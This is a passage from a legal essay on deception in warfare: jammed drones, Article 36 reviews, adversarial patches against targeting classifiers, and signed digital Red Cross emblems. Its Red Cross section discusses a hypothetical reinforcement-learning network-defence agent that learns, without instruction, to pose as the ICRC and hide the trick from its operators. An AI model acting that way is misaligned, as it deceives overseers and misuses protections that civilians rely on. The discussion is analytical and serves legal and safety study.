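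Van Benthem and Schmitt are also warier than Schmitt and Klonowska about whether recklessness is enough for a use of force. Russia knows that Ukrainian defences sometimes deflect its drones towards other European countries. If a foreseeable risk sufficed, Russia might be using force against Romania every time it launched drones near the border, and Ukraine might be using force against Latvia every time it attacked Ust-Luga. The other side's interference arguably breaks the chain of causation in these cases, but nobody else intervenes when Ukraine fires air defence missiles near a border to protect its own cities. Van Benthem and Schmitt reserve judgement on recklessness and think governments have been wise not to extend the ban on the use of force.

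Their caution is convincing for ordinary risk, but less so for a state that watches drones fall on its neighbour for months, has another way to protect its ports and changes nothing. Such conscious disregard is much closer to purpose than to carelessness. In any case, the neighbour can claim compensation without relying on the ban on force, because the rule on sovereignty covers accidents.

### A jammed drone and an apartment block

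Those rules protect states outside the war. If a diverted drone falls on people inside one of the warring states, the rules on attacks apply. Maxime Nijs, a researcher at Ghent University, analyses such a case in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026). A state called Beta fires several satellite-guided drones at the military headquarters of its enemy, Alpha. Alpha jams satellite navigation across the area. One drone veers off, hits a nearby apartment building and kills several civilians.

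Beta did not target civilians, because it directed its drones at a headquarters, which is a military objective. Nijs follows the usual view that lawyers judge an attack by what the attacker could know beforehand rather than by what it hit. Some scholars, such as Hill-Cawthorne, interpret the principle of distinction differently.

Nijs thinks Alpha, the side under attack, was itself carrying out an attack. Jamming a radio station hurts nobody, so lawyers have not counted it as violence. Jamming explosive drones is different because the operator expects at least some to crash and be destroyed, and perhaps to kill someone.

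Boothby and the Oslo Manual's commentary take the contrary view that Alpha did not attack anyone, because it only deflected Beta's violence and did not choose where the drones would fall. It does seem perverse to call a state the attacker for trying not to be hit.

But a gunner who shoots down the same drone is carrying out an attack and must consider where the debris will fall, often within seconds. It would be odd if Alpha could escape that duty by using a transmitter instead of a gun. Jamming over a whole district may also last for days, which gives commanders time to think. Nijs therefore has the better argument about planned jamming of explosive drones, while Boothby's view is better suited to last-second deflection.

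Nijs's account also explains how the jamming can be violence "against the adversary" even though the dead were Alpha's own citizens. Alpha targeted Beta's drones, which are military objectives, and the deaths were incidental harm. If Alpha had instead spoofed the drones into flying to civilian buildings in Beta, it would have chosen those buildings as targets and violated the rule of distinction.

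As an attacker, Alpha must weigh the expected civilian harm against the advantage of stopping the drones. This is hard because Alpha may not know where the drones will crash or whether they have a second way to navigate. If they do, the jamming may achieve little, and the less certain the advantage, the less civilian harm it can justify. In a dense city, Alpha must also consider other defences, such as guns or lasers, if they are available and likely to harm fewer people.

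### What the launching side must do about jamming

Beta has duties of its own if it knows, or should know, that Alpha uses jamming. If Beta launches ten drones and expects jamming to divert six, it can count on the military advantage of only about four hits, which justifies less civilian harm around the headquarters than ten hits would.

Nijs does not think Beta has to count the people the six diverted drones might kill, because their deaths would result from Alpha's attack. The same would be true of deaths from falling debris if Alpha had shot the drones down. But if Boothby is right that Alpha is not an attacker, the only attack is Beta's, and Beta should count the deaths as physical effects of it.

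Each side could therefore choose the view that excuses it from weighing the residents' lives. Alpha could adopt Boothby's view and say it was only deflecting an attack, while Beta could adopt Nijs's and say the jamming was Alpha's attack. Neither would then count the residents. It would be safer to require both sides to count any deaths they can foresee. Counting the same people twice would do no harm, because each side is judging only its own operation.

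Nijs does require Beta to make its drones resistant to jamming. The duty of constant care may oblige a party to take all feasible measures to keep its weapons robust against known interference, for instance by combining satellite navigation with another method. Nijs wants states to consider this when they first review a weapon and to keep checking once they use it. A party that knows about the jamming and takes no feasible measures against it might even breach the ban on indiscriminate attacks, because it would be launching weapons it cannot reliably direct at a military target.

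After March 2026 Ukraine could not treat jamming near the Baltic borders as a surprise. It is less clear how much Ukraine could do about the jamming, since the public does not know what navigation equipment its drones carry. The duty covers only what is feasible, and a country under invasion may be unable to afford expensive instruments for single-use drones.

Hardening a drone against jamming can also create new errors. One way to keep a drone useful when jamming blocks satellite navigation is to have an onboard camera find the target. If the conjecture about Rēzekne is correct, such a camera led the drone to the Latvian tanks. Allowing a drone to attack by sight only when its software could determine with fair confidence which country it was over would make Latvia safer, but the drone would also abort more attacks on real targets in Russia.

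### More than one responsible state

Schmitt and Klonowska concentrate on Russia, but part of their reasoning applies to Ukraine too. They argue that the drones would not have entered Baltic airspace without Russia's interference, but the same is true of Ukraine's decision to launch them. If sovereignty protects Latvia even from accidents, Ukraine may also have violated Latvia's sovereignty. Ukraine's right of self-defence is against Russia and does not obviously excuse damage in Latvia. Ukraine could answer that Russia's interference was the real cause, though this argument would be stronger for the first stray drone than for later ones.

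Latvia could therefore have a claim against both states, and neither could defeat it merely by showing that the other was also at fault. Latvia has pursued only Russia, with a formal protest after the May strike. This is understandable because Latvia supports Ukraine and sees Russia's invasion as the cause of the problem. Sprūds lost office over the same strike, although nobody suggests that Latvia broke international law.

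No individual has been punished for the stray drones in Finland or the strike on Auvere. Finnish prosecutors found no grounds for criminal liability, and Estonian prosecutors could not establish that anyone was responsible. A state could still owe compensation, but the claimant has to prove what happened. Estonia would struggle to claim compensation for the chimney from either Russia or Ukraine, because it cannot show whose drone hit the chimney or what sent the drone there.

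## Weapon reviews and testing: what the fooled party must do in advance

A state that flies drones through known jamming must do what is feasible to keep them on course. But engineers choose the sensors and train the software before the drones fly, and those choices largely determine what a commander can do in the field. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies at this earlier stage. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

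### What a legal review can decide

Fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 article cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), although more than 170 have joined the Protocol. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough they are.

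The reviewer first asks whether a specific rule bans the weapon, and then whether a general rule limits its use. Reviewers often approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes civilians from combatants accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of conditions for using it.

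Buchan lists deception among the main difficulties in reviewing AI, and gives the example of an enemy who alters a school bus's appearance so that a system mistakes it for a military transport. Buchan says technical experts must convince the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may restrict it to defence, to stable surroundings or to direct human control, and should reject it if those limits would not be enough. Even the best published defences fail against many attacks, so few experts could honestly call an image classifier secure without qualification, and reviews should usually result in conditions on the system's use.

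Reviewers judge a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Expected use includes facing enemy tricks, because any army at war should expect its enemy to try to deceive it. These tricks are not misuse, which is something a weapon's own users do. A review based only on images that nobody has tampered with would therefore miss part of the weapon's expected use.

The duty also covers some software that does not fire weapons. Lavender is an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. Buchan treats it as a means of warfare because it informs targeting, even though people make the final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a separate program that recommends targets might escape review there.

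A state that buys a system must review it itself, not rely on the seller's assurances. This may be difficult if the seller controls the model. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes how a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic grew into a confrontation over who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits on AI in war.

### How a review could test for deception

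Article 36 prescribes no method, but research on adversarial examples suggests one. The reviewer would first describe the likely enemy's aims, knowledge and abilities, as Gilmer and colleagues recommend. A separate team would then get the classifier and full details of its defences, and try to fool it with real objects and signals. The team should also try tricks that need no computing, such as putting tyres on an aircraft's wing or a heater inside a dummy tank.

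The results should list false positives and false negatives separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide the fact that a weapon rarely misses a tank but often mistakes buses for tanks. They should also include how long the team searched for attacks. Even if a weapon makes no wrongful strike in 300 independent trials of one trick, its true error rate for that trick could be close to 1 per cent. The trials also provide almost no evidence about tricks the team did not think of.

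Reviewers can prepare for tricks they haven't foreseen by limiting the damage an error could do. A drone that can attack only within a small area for 20 minutes, and then needs an operator's approval to continue, will do less harm when it is fooled, even if nobody ever learns what the trick was.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is an internal policy on weapons that choose or help to engage targets. It requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapons work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Designers must also make any AI in the weapons resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing".

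The directive's definitions count a successful deception as a failure of the deployer's weapon. The listed causes of *failure* include jamming, spoofing, decoys and enemy infiltration of the supply chain, which would cover poisoned training data. An *unintended engagement* is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. If an American sentry gun shot villagers because of a patterned figurine, the directive would treat this as a failure of the gun, even if the enemy had committed a war crime by handing out the figurine.

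Three senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input, once before formal development and again before fielding. For the second approval, they must confirm that testers considered possible enemy actions, that engineers can reprogram the system quickly, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings and data that could cause failures. A modified version needs a new senior review if it is likely to face countermeasures substantially different from those the officials considered before.

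But the directive sets no limit on how often a deceived weapon may hit the wrong target. Its standard is to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

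Some weapons are exempt from that review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The exemption makes sense because these systems must react quickly and do not aim at people, but it depends on the system identifying its targets correctly. If an enemy made an airliner look like a missile, a weapon approved for use against objects would kill passengers. The directive's general testing rules still apply to these systems, so testers should try such deceptions.

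In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says the department maintains in its directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require an operator to approve each strike. It defines autonomous weapons as ones that can select and engage targets without further intervention.

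### Whether the directive has changed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), calls for faster adoption of AI but also requires the AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The definition does not mention enemies, but the order also calls for standard methods of testing national security AI.

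Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still called the update pending in late July. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that an update should also cover the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets, because the current text excludes systems that are not weapons.

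Congress may turn part of this policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put the existing review process into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that systems work as expected against adaptive adversaries, and would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But the Pentagon's budget request for that year would cut the office's funding by two thirds, and testing against a skilled adversary needs specialists and time.

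### The missing test for protected emblems

A weapon can pass every test of whether it recognises tanks without ever being tested on whether it recognises a red cross. In April 2026 Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reported that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. This is consistent with the text of Directive 3000.09, which requires reviewers to check that a weapon's design accounts for risks to "non-targets" but does not mention emblems.

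The four attacks that open the article support its argument less well. In Kabul in August 2021, an American drone strike killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into a car, and nine other people, seven of them children. In November 2023, an Israeli missile killed a woman and her three granddaughters in southern Lebanon after the family had also loaded water jugs into a car. The article suggests that software trained to spot car bombs may have flagged both cars, but says it is impossible to know how the targets were chosen. It also says AI's part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is unclear.

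None of the four examples is a known case of software misreading a protected emblem. The article does not say that either car carried one, and a school is protected without one. The vehicles in the World Central Kitchen convoy that Israel struck in April 2024 were visibly marked, but an aid organisation's logo is not one of the emblems that the treaties recognise, such as the red cross. The examples are better evidence that people and software may misread ordinary civilian behaviour.

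The article mainly proposes a pass/fail test in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before deployment, commanders would also have to confirm that testers had taken account of local aid organisations and civilian conditions. These requirements are sensible and easy to meet, but a system that always spared anything with a red cross would be as easy to exploit as the one that spared the false medical convoy. Testers should therefore also include dirty or half-hidden emblems, hospitals that display none, and forged emblems, which should prompt another check rather than a strike.

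The article also claims that omitting the requirement falls "patently short" of the American duty to take feasible precautions. This goes too far, because an army could meet that duty in other ways, such as by keeping up-to-date lists of hospitals and having officers check every target against them. Völkerrechtsblog makes a better legal argument, which is that the duty to verify targets requires an army that uses AI to choose them to take steps to ensure the AI is accurate and reliable. On this view, someone has to test how the system handles protected places, whether or not the test involves an emblem.

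### Known and unknown interference

Boothby holds that a weapon must be able to withstand the interference its deployer knows about. Kwik similarly limits the deployer's duties to deceptions it could foresee and identify. Both limits follow from the rule on feasible precautions, since a deployer cannot guard specifically against a deception that nobody has thought of.

How much this requires depends on what counts as "known". If the rule covers only the exact patterns a deployer knows, an enemy can get around it by printing a slightly different one. For more than a decade, researchers have published patterns that fool classifiers, so a designer can be almost sure that some pattern will fool a new classifier without knowing which one. Kwik's word "identify" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean identifying the particular patch or only the kind of deception.

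The broader reading is better because a designer can prepare for a kind of attack. A designer who expects patches can train the classifier against many of them, add an infrared sensor, or limit where the weapon operates. On the narrow reading, the deployer would have no duty to civilians to guard against a new patch, even though patches are among the most studied attacks on image classifiers.

If responsibility depended only on what a state actually knew, states would also benefit from not testing their weapons. Nijs avoids this problem by asking what a party knows or should know about an enemy's jamming. A party that deploys a classifier should at least know the weaknesses that a competent team would find with reasonable effort. That standard is becoming more demanding because AI agents can now carry out some adaptive attacks that used to take an expert's time.

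Even a reasonable search for ways to deceive the classifier will miss some. If one of these tricks leads the weapon to kill civilians, the deployer may have broken no rule by fielding the weapon. The deployer must still supervise the weapon and stop an attack once the mistake is apparent, whether or not it foresaw the trick.

### Honest mistakes by soldiers and designers

The law does not punish people merely for being wrong. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated the Norwegian region of Finnmark because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his army through it, which they never did. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948, because he could honestly have judged the destruction necessary from what he knew at the time. Lawyers now usually ask what a reasonable commander would have believed from the information available. When Britain ratified the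 Protocol, it declared that commanders have to act on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time.

A designer may have 18 months to decide how a classifier should treat cars, while a soldier at a checkpoint may have three seconds to decide whether an approaching car is a threat. The designer can also read the research, commission tests and ask the army for more footage. Because far more information is reasonably available to the designer, fewer of the designer's mistakes are reasonable. However, the soldier can see the street, while the designer does not know which streets the weapon will watch. A reasonable designer would allow for this by telling commanders where the system is unreliable and building in a way to stop the system.

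The designer's mistake can also affect many more people than a soldier's misjudgment of one car. If a setting causes one wrongful strike in every thousand engagements, 200 weapons with 50 engagements each will make about ten such strikes.

Article 57 addresses those who "plan or decide upon an attack". A designer usually does neither, so the standard does not apply to designers directly. Their work still affects the state's responsibility. If officials approved a system after skipping an obvious test, the operator who later trusted it may have made an honest mistake, but the state cannot cite the operator's ignorance as proof that it took feasible precautions.

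Official language tends to hide this difference. Crootof (2026) recalls in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the United States called the 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, a "tragic incident", and the 2021 Kabul strike a "tragic mistake". Both descriptions can be true of the people who fired, but investigators still need to ask whether someone with more time could have prevented the error.

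### Whether a human check is a fail-safe

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, argue for human control as a "fail-safe" against adversarial inputs. They point out that no software patch can remove a classifier's weakness to these inputs, because it comes from the way the classifier learns. A person would never mistake a slightly altered picture of a bus for an ostrich, so a person who checks targets can prevent some disastrous errors.

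Engineers call a device fail-safe if it goes into a safe state when something breaks, as a train's brakes do when they lose air pressure. A human check works this way only if the weapon holds fire until someone approves the strike. Many systems give the operator a veto instead, so the weapon fires unless someone stops it. If the enemy jams the radio link, a weapon that needs approval stays silent, while a weapon with a veto carries on without supervision. (Holding fire is safe for the people in front of the weapon, though perhaps not for the soldiers it protects.)

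Requiring the operator's approval does not help if a good disguise fools the operator too. The software's explanation of its decision can also mislead the operator. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The classifier still labelled it correctly, but its explanation module attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky behind the truck. An enemy who could do this on purpose might make a correct warning look like nonsense, or give a wrong label a convincing explanation.

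People also misidentify targets. In Kabul, people mistook the water jugs for explosives, and the Pentagon's inspector general cited confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one already expects. A classifier that has just labelled a car "bomb" creates such an expectation. Operators would check the classifier more independently if some of them judged the image before seeing the label.

Amoroso and colleagues concede that enemies can also attack systems that only advise people, and they ask for precautions against such attacks. With this concession, their argument is persuasive for weapons that might kill people, as long as nobody treats the human check as a reason to test the software less. "Fail-safe" is too strong a word for that check. A reviewer should test the operator and the software together, using deceptions designed to fool both, and record how often these lead to a wrongful strike.

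### What the talks on autonomous weapons ask for

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013 but have said fairly little about deception. Under the non-binding guiding principles they adopted in 2019, those developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards against "hacking or data spoofing" and make risk assessment part of design and testing. The principles do not specify how robust a weapon must be.

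The ICRC, a non-state participant in the talks, proposed a stricter rule in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Amoroso and colleagues see a problem with the predictability test, because a system that is predictable in ordinary use can become unpredictable when attacked. Taken strictly, the rule might ban every weapon that uses a neural network to recognise targets, but if it covers only ordinary conditions, it would not cover those an enemy creates. Negotiators could address this by requiring predictable limits on what a deceived weapon can do, even if nobody can predict its every error.

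On 21 November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, as The Science Diplomat reported that month. Governments have not decided whether the text will be legally binding. Until they agree on more precise rules, Article 36, the duty to take precautions and each army's own policies will determine how robust a weapon has to be.

### One review worked through

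Suppose a state wants to field a drone that circles over a road and attacks armoured vehicles. In tests, its classifier wrongly identifies 10 of every 1,000 ordinary civilian vehicles as armoured. Researchers have published an adversarial patch that makes it misidentify a civilian truck as armoured 60 per cent of the time. A defence reduces this to 9 per cent but doubles the errors on ordinary vehicles to 20 per 1,000.

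If the enemy has put patches on 50 of the 1,000 civilian vehicles on a road, the drone wrongly flags about 40 vehicles without the defence and about 24 with it. If only 5 carry patches, the defence raises the number of wrongful flags from about 13 to about 20. It reduces wrongful flags only when more than about 19 vehicles carry patches. The reviewer could therefore require the defence where there are signs that the enemy is using many patches. The reviewer could also require an operator to approve every strike wherever there is civilian traffic, since even 13 wrongful strikes would be terrible.

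Suppose the state ignores the second condition and fields the drone with the defence running. Three months later, the drone destroys a tractor and kills two farmers. The enemy had discovered that the classifier misclassifies a certain stack of ribbed roofing sheets as armour, and had sold the sheets cheaply in nearby villages. Nobody had published this trick, and a competent test team had missed it. The table applies each view to this case.

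| View | Before fielding | In use | After the tractor strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, as Buchan reads it | Test for deception and attach conditions | Follow the conditions | New review if engineers materially change the drone |
| Directive 3000.09 | Test against adaptive enemies and get senior approval | Monitor for changes that call for more testing | Correct the software and test it again |
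| Boothby | Withstand the known patch | Withstand any further interference that becomes known | Withstand the roofing sheets too |
| Kwik | Resist deceptions the deployer can foresee and identify | Supervise the drone and intervene if it endangers civilians | Treat the trick as foreseeable |
| Amoroso and colleagues | Design for human control and protect against known weaknesses | Have a person make the decision to strike | Use the drone's records to check that a person was in control |

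Probably only the last view, if followed, would have saved the farmers, because an operator looking at the image would have seen a tractor. On the other views, the state could argue that it had no reason to expect this particular trick. But it had already ignored its own reviewer's condition, which was a much clearer failure than the classifier's mistake because the condition was feasible and would have worked even if nobody knew about the roofing sheets.

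Buchan rejects continuous review and reads Article 36 as requiring a new review only after a material change to the weapon or to the state's legal obligations. The enemy's trick changes neither, so on this reading a state could keep flying the same drone after the strike without another review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service, which fits this case better. Either way, Article 57 would make it hard to justify further unsupervised flights over farmland before engineers have fixed the fault.

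Other units also have to learn of the trick. If one brigade finds the roofing sheets in the wreckage on Monday and another brigade's drone hits a second tractor on Wednesday, the second commander may have made an honest mistake. But the state had two days to pass on what the first brigade found, so it would struggle to show that it had taken every feasible precaution. The Senate committee's proposed record of failures and near misses would help only if its warnings reached commanders in the field quickly.

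## Red Cross identity in computer networks: false claims and signed emblems

A deployer can test its weapon against enemy tricks and still be surprised by a trick its own software has learned. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, a defence technology executive, imagine an army that uses an autonomous software agent to defend its computer network. Engineers train the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward. The engineers reward the agent for reducing successful intrusions.

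The agent can set up decoys, such as a fake server that wastes an intruder's time. It might learn from records of past attacks that intruders attack Red Cross systems less often than others, and it may also be able to read online that the law protects the Red Cross. If making the army's network look like the ICRC's reduces intrusions, training will reinforce the trick, even though the operators never asked for it. They may notice only that attacks have become rarer.

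Falsely claiming Red Cross identity works only on enemies who respect the Red Cross. Securing one's own computers seems so harmless that Kwik and Wiese knew of nobody who had objected to AI that only defends networks.

### Misuse without intent

The disguise is not perfidy, because nobody intended a betrayal and nobody died. But Article 38 separately bans improper use of the red cross, and Kwik and Wiese conclude that the ban applies even if the operators neither intended nor foresaw the misuse. They cite a commentary by Michael Bothe and colleagues, under which improper use is a breach "whether or not deception was consummated".

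That passage shows that the deception need not succeed, but it does not address intent. Article 38 is better evidence on intent, because it requires misuse of the cultural emblem to be deliberate but does not require this for the red cross. If an agent posed as a museum under the cultural emblem, its state might therefore not be in breach until someone noticed the disguise and left it in place.

Article 38 also avoids the dispute over whether a machine can be the victim of perfidy, because displaying the emblem improperly is a violation whether it fools a human analyst, an automated attack program or nobody.

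The army's state would be in breach from the moment the false emblem appeared. The operators would probably have committed no crime if they did not know about the emblem, but they would have to remove it as soon as they found it.

### Posing as a civilian or an enemy

The agent could instead make the network look like a furniture company's. Kwik and Wiese think this is lawful if the agent only defends the network. They compare it to camouflage, since it does not kill, injure or capture anyone. The disguise would be much harder to justify if the agent also struck back at intruders and used its civilian appearance to get harmful code into a system that keeps people alive.

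The agent might also copy the enemy's own network. The text of Article 39 forbids using enemy insignia to support an attack or to shield military operations, and a defensive agent would be doing the latter. On a narrower view, the law forbids only use in support of an attack, but a party to the Protocol would struggle to rely on that view.

### What counts as an emblem in a network

A red cross displayed on a fake website clearly counts as a protective sign. Kwik and Wiese report that lawyers disagree about whether a domain name, an IP address (a numerical internet address) or metadata (descriptive information attached to files and messages) can also count as one.

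The argument against treating a false address as a false emblem is that the treaty protects particular emblems and signals, and a string of characters is not one of them. The argument in favour is that an attack program may use addresses, rather than the images on a website, to determine what to spare. A false address would then have the same effect on the program as a red cross painted on a roof has on a pilot.

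The second argument is stronger for a domain name that people associate with the ICRC than for metadata. A network might resemble a hospital's in many small ways, such as its software versions or busiest hours, and an army could not know which ones to avoid. The ban should probably cover identifiers that a protected organisation publicly uses as its own, but not statistical resemblance.

The dispute also matters to people who are not fighting. Kwik and Wiese warn that decoys can collect sensitive data from genuine internet users. Someone looking for a missing relative might type the relative's name and last known address into a fake Red Cross page run by an army.

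To prevent such disguises, Kwik and Wiese suggest training the agent further on which domains, signs and addresses it must not copy. They admit that this is technically difficult because the agent can take so many actions in so many situations. They also want protected organisations to adopt identifiers that an agent cannot copy.

### How the signed emblem works

The ICRC began looking for such an identifier in 2020. According to the ICRC (2022), its researchers developed three options: a label in a domain name (as in "www.hospital.emblem"), a marker built into IP addresses, and the Authenticated Digital Emblem (ADEM), which researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Bonn proposed.

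ADEM relies on digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. But anyone can create such keys, as Felix Linker and David Basin pointed out for the ICRC (2021). A signature alone therefore does not show that the signer is a hospital, so someone else has to vouch for the signer.

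Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out the procedure. For a hospital that wants to mark its patient-records server, it would work roughly like this:

1. The hospital puts its public key into a web certificate, which goes into permanent public logs. It then cannot show different keys to different visitors, or later deny having used one.
2. An authority, such as a state or a non-governmental organisation, signs an *endorsement*. This confirms that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. It can also limit which addresses the hospital may mark and how long each emblem lasts.
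3. The hospital signs the emblem, a short file listing the protected addresses and the dates between which it is valid. Linker's sample emblem lasts about 31 days.
4. A visitor's software fetches the emblem and the endorsement. It checks the signatures, the dates, the limits and the log entry, and then whether the visitor already trusts the authority's key.

The software returns one of eight grades. The highest means an authority the visitor trusts has endorsed the hospital. A much lower one means the signatures are valid but the visitor has no reason to trust any of the keys. Linker strongly advises against accepting an emblem with that grade unless the visitor can confirm the key another way. The grade exists for emergencies, when a hospital can tell people its key but has no time to set up the rest.

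Visitors choose which authorities to trust, and Linker suggests that military units could use the keys of their own state and its allies. This does not help much in war, because the hospitals an army might attack are mostly the enemy's, and the enemy's government will usually have endorsed them. The design allows a neutral state to add a second endorsement. Without that endorsement, an army's software may grade a genuine emblem as untrusted. An untrusted result is a reason to investigate further, but it does not give the army a right to attack.

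D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, reject central control of the digital emblem because each competent authority must be able to decide when and where to display it, as it can with a painted one. Their argument counts against an international register of approved hospitals, although a register would be simpler. When testing began in July 2026, it was still undecided who should confirm that an organisation is really humanitarian, according to SRF's *Digitales Rotes Kreuz*.

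### Why the check must be secret

An army planning a cyber operation will typically choose a target first and then check whether it carries an emblem. If the target's operators could detect the check, they would know that an attack might be coming. An army could even put emblems on its own servers to get such warnings. Attackers would have good reason not to check at all if checks were detectable, so *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) requires that checking a war emblem be undetectable.

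A pilot can look for a painted cross on a hospital roof without the people inside knowing. If an emblem is stored as an ordinary file on a server, however, the server's administrator can see who opens it, as *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) points out. ADEM can instead send emblems through routine traffic, such as the lookups that turn domain names into addresses, so an attacker's check may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary visit. Fainchtein and colleagues accept that some parties may still be able to detect a check, but want each design to specify who could do so and under what conditions.

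Keeping emblem checks secret makes it harder to hold attackers to account. After an attack on a hospital, investigators may be able to prove that the emblem was there and that anyone could have verified it. They cannot prove that the attacker checked it unless the attacker kept a record, because a system that gave the hospital such proof would also reveal the check. This lack of proof need not prevent a case against the attacker's state. Fainchtein and colleagues hold that armed forces must check whether their targets bear an emblem, so failing to check would be a poor excuse.

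### Tests and negotiations up to late 2026

The ICRC chose ADEM after nearly four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. By December 2025, ADEM had been tested at an exercise run by CCDCOE. The ICRC presented the prototype in Geneva on 9 July 2026, and several national Red Cross societies have also tried it, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. The next phase of testing will take several years. Such tests can show whether software reliably finds and verifies the emblem, but not whether an enemy will respect it.

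The technical standards are at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, set up a working group in 2025. The charter in the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* requires the group to agree on requirements, then an overall architecture, then a protocol. In July 2026 the group was still revising the requirements, and Linker's specification was only an individual proposal. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is preparing a technical report on war emblems. ITU-T's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* (2025) schedules the report for January 2028.

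The first IETF standard will cover only things identified by a domain name. The charter excludes Bluetooth and other short-range signals, so the standard could mark a hospital's server but would not let a drone verify an ambulance. It would have been of little use to the defenders who faced the false medical convoy.

Witnesses can photograph misuse of a painted emblem, but misuse of a digital emblem on a vehicle could go unnoticed. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that a drone might spare the vehicle because of the emblem without notifying the drone's operators. Deployers could reduce this risk by making their weapons record every target they spare and the emblem that led them to spare it, at least where the weapon can send the record back.

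Diplomatic support for the digital emblem is broad but not yet binding. In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes the 196 states party to the Geneva Conventions, by consensus adopted a resolution encouraging the ICRC to keep consulting on the emblem. On 2 November 2026 a Chinese internet conference in Wuzhen named the project one of its "outstanding cases", according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

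States could give the digital emblem legal force by amending the annex to Additional Protocol I that already defines a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, or by negotiating a new protocol. Amending the annex would be faster and easier, but the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that including the digital emblem in the treaties would make the existing rules on emblems apply to it fully, along with states' duty to suppress abuse. Until it is included, a forged digital emblem raises the same legal dispute as a false domain name.

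### What a signature changes

The army's defensive agent could copy pictures from the ICRC's website, but it could not sign an emblem as the ICRC because it lacks the ICRC's private key. An attack program that checks signatures therefore does not have to judge whether a network looks humanitarian, and the techniques that make a classifier mistake a turtle for a rifle would not help anyone forge a signature. Kwik and Wiese think defensive agents are extremely unlikely to fake such emblems.

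Signed emblems are reliable only if the keys stay secret. A thief with a hospital's key could sign false emblems, so Fainchtein and colleagues require either that keys can be revoked or that credentials expire quickly. Someone might also reuse an emblem that its owner has taken down.

*Oblivious Digital Tokens* describes how a dishonest administrator could, without stealing anything, route an unprotected computer's traffic through a device that carries a genuine emblem. ADEM's list of addresses is not enough to prevent this, because the traffic does come from a protected address. An agent that defended both a military hospital and a headquarters might discover the same method.

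A state could also lie by endorsing its command server as a hospital. ADEM's rules allow emblems only for services used solely for protected purposes, but a signature proves only who made the claim, so it can't rule out a false one. The public logs would make it difficult for the state to blame an impostor, but that helps investigators after the event more than it helps an enemy deciding whether to trust the emblem.

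Most civilians would gain nothing from ADEM, because they have no emblem to sign. Fainchtein and colleagues note that many medical charities use their own logos even where they could use the red cross. They also note that standards bodies could later define emblems for schools or water supplies, but a farmer on a tractor would still have no emblem, and an attacker would still have to recognise the farmer as a civilian.

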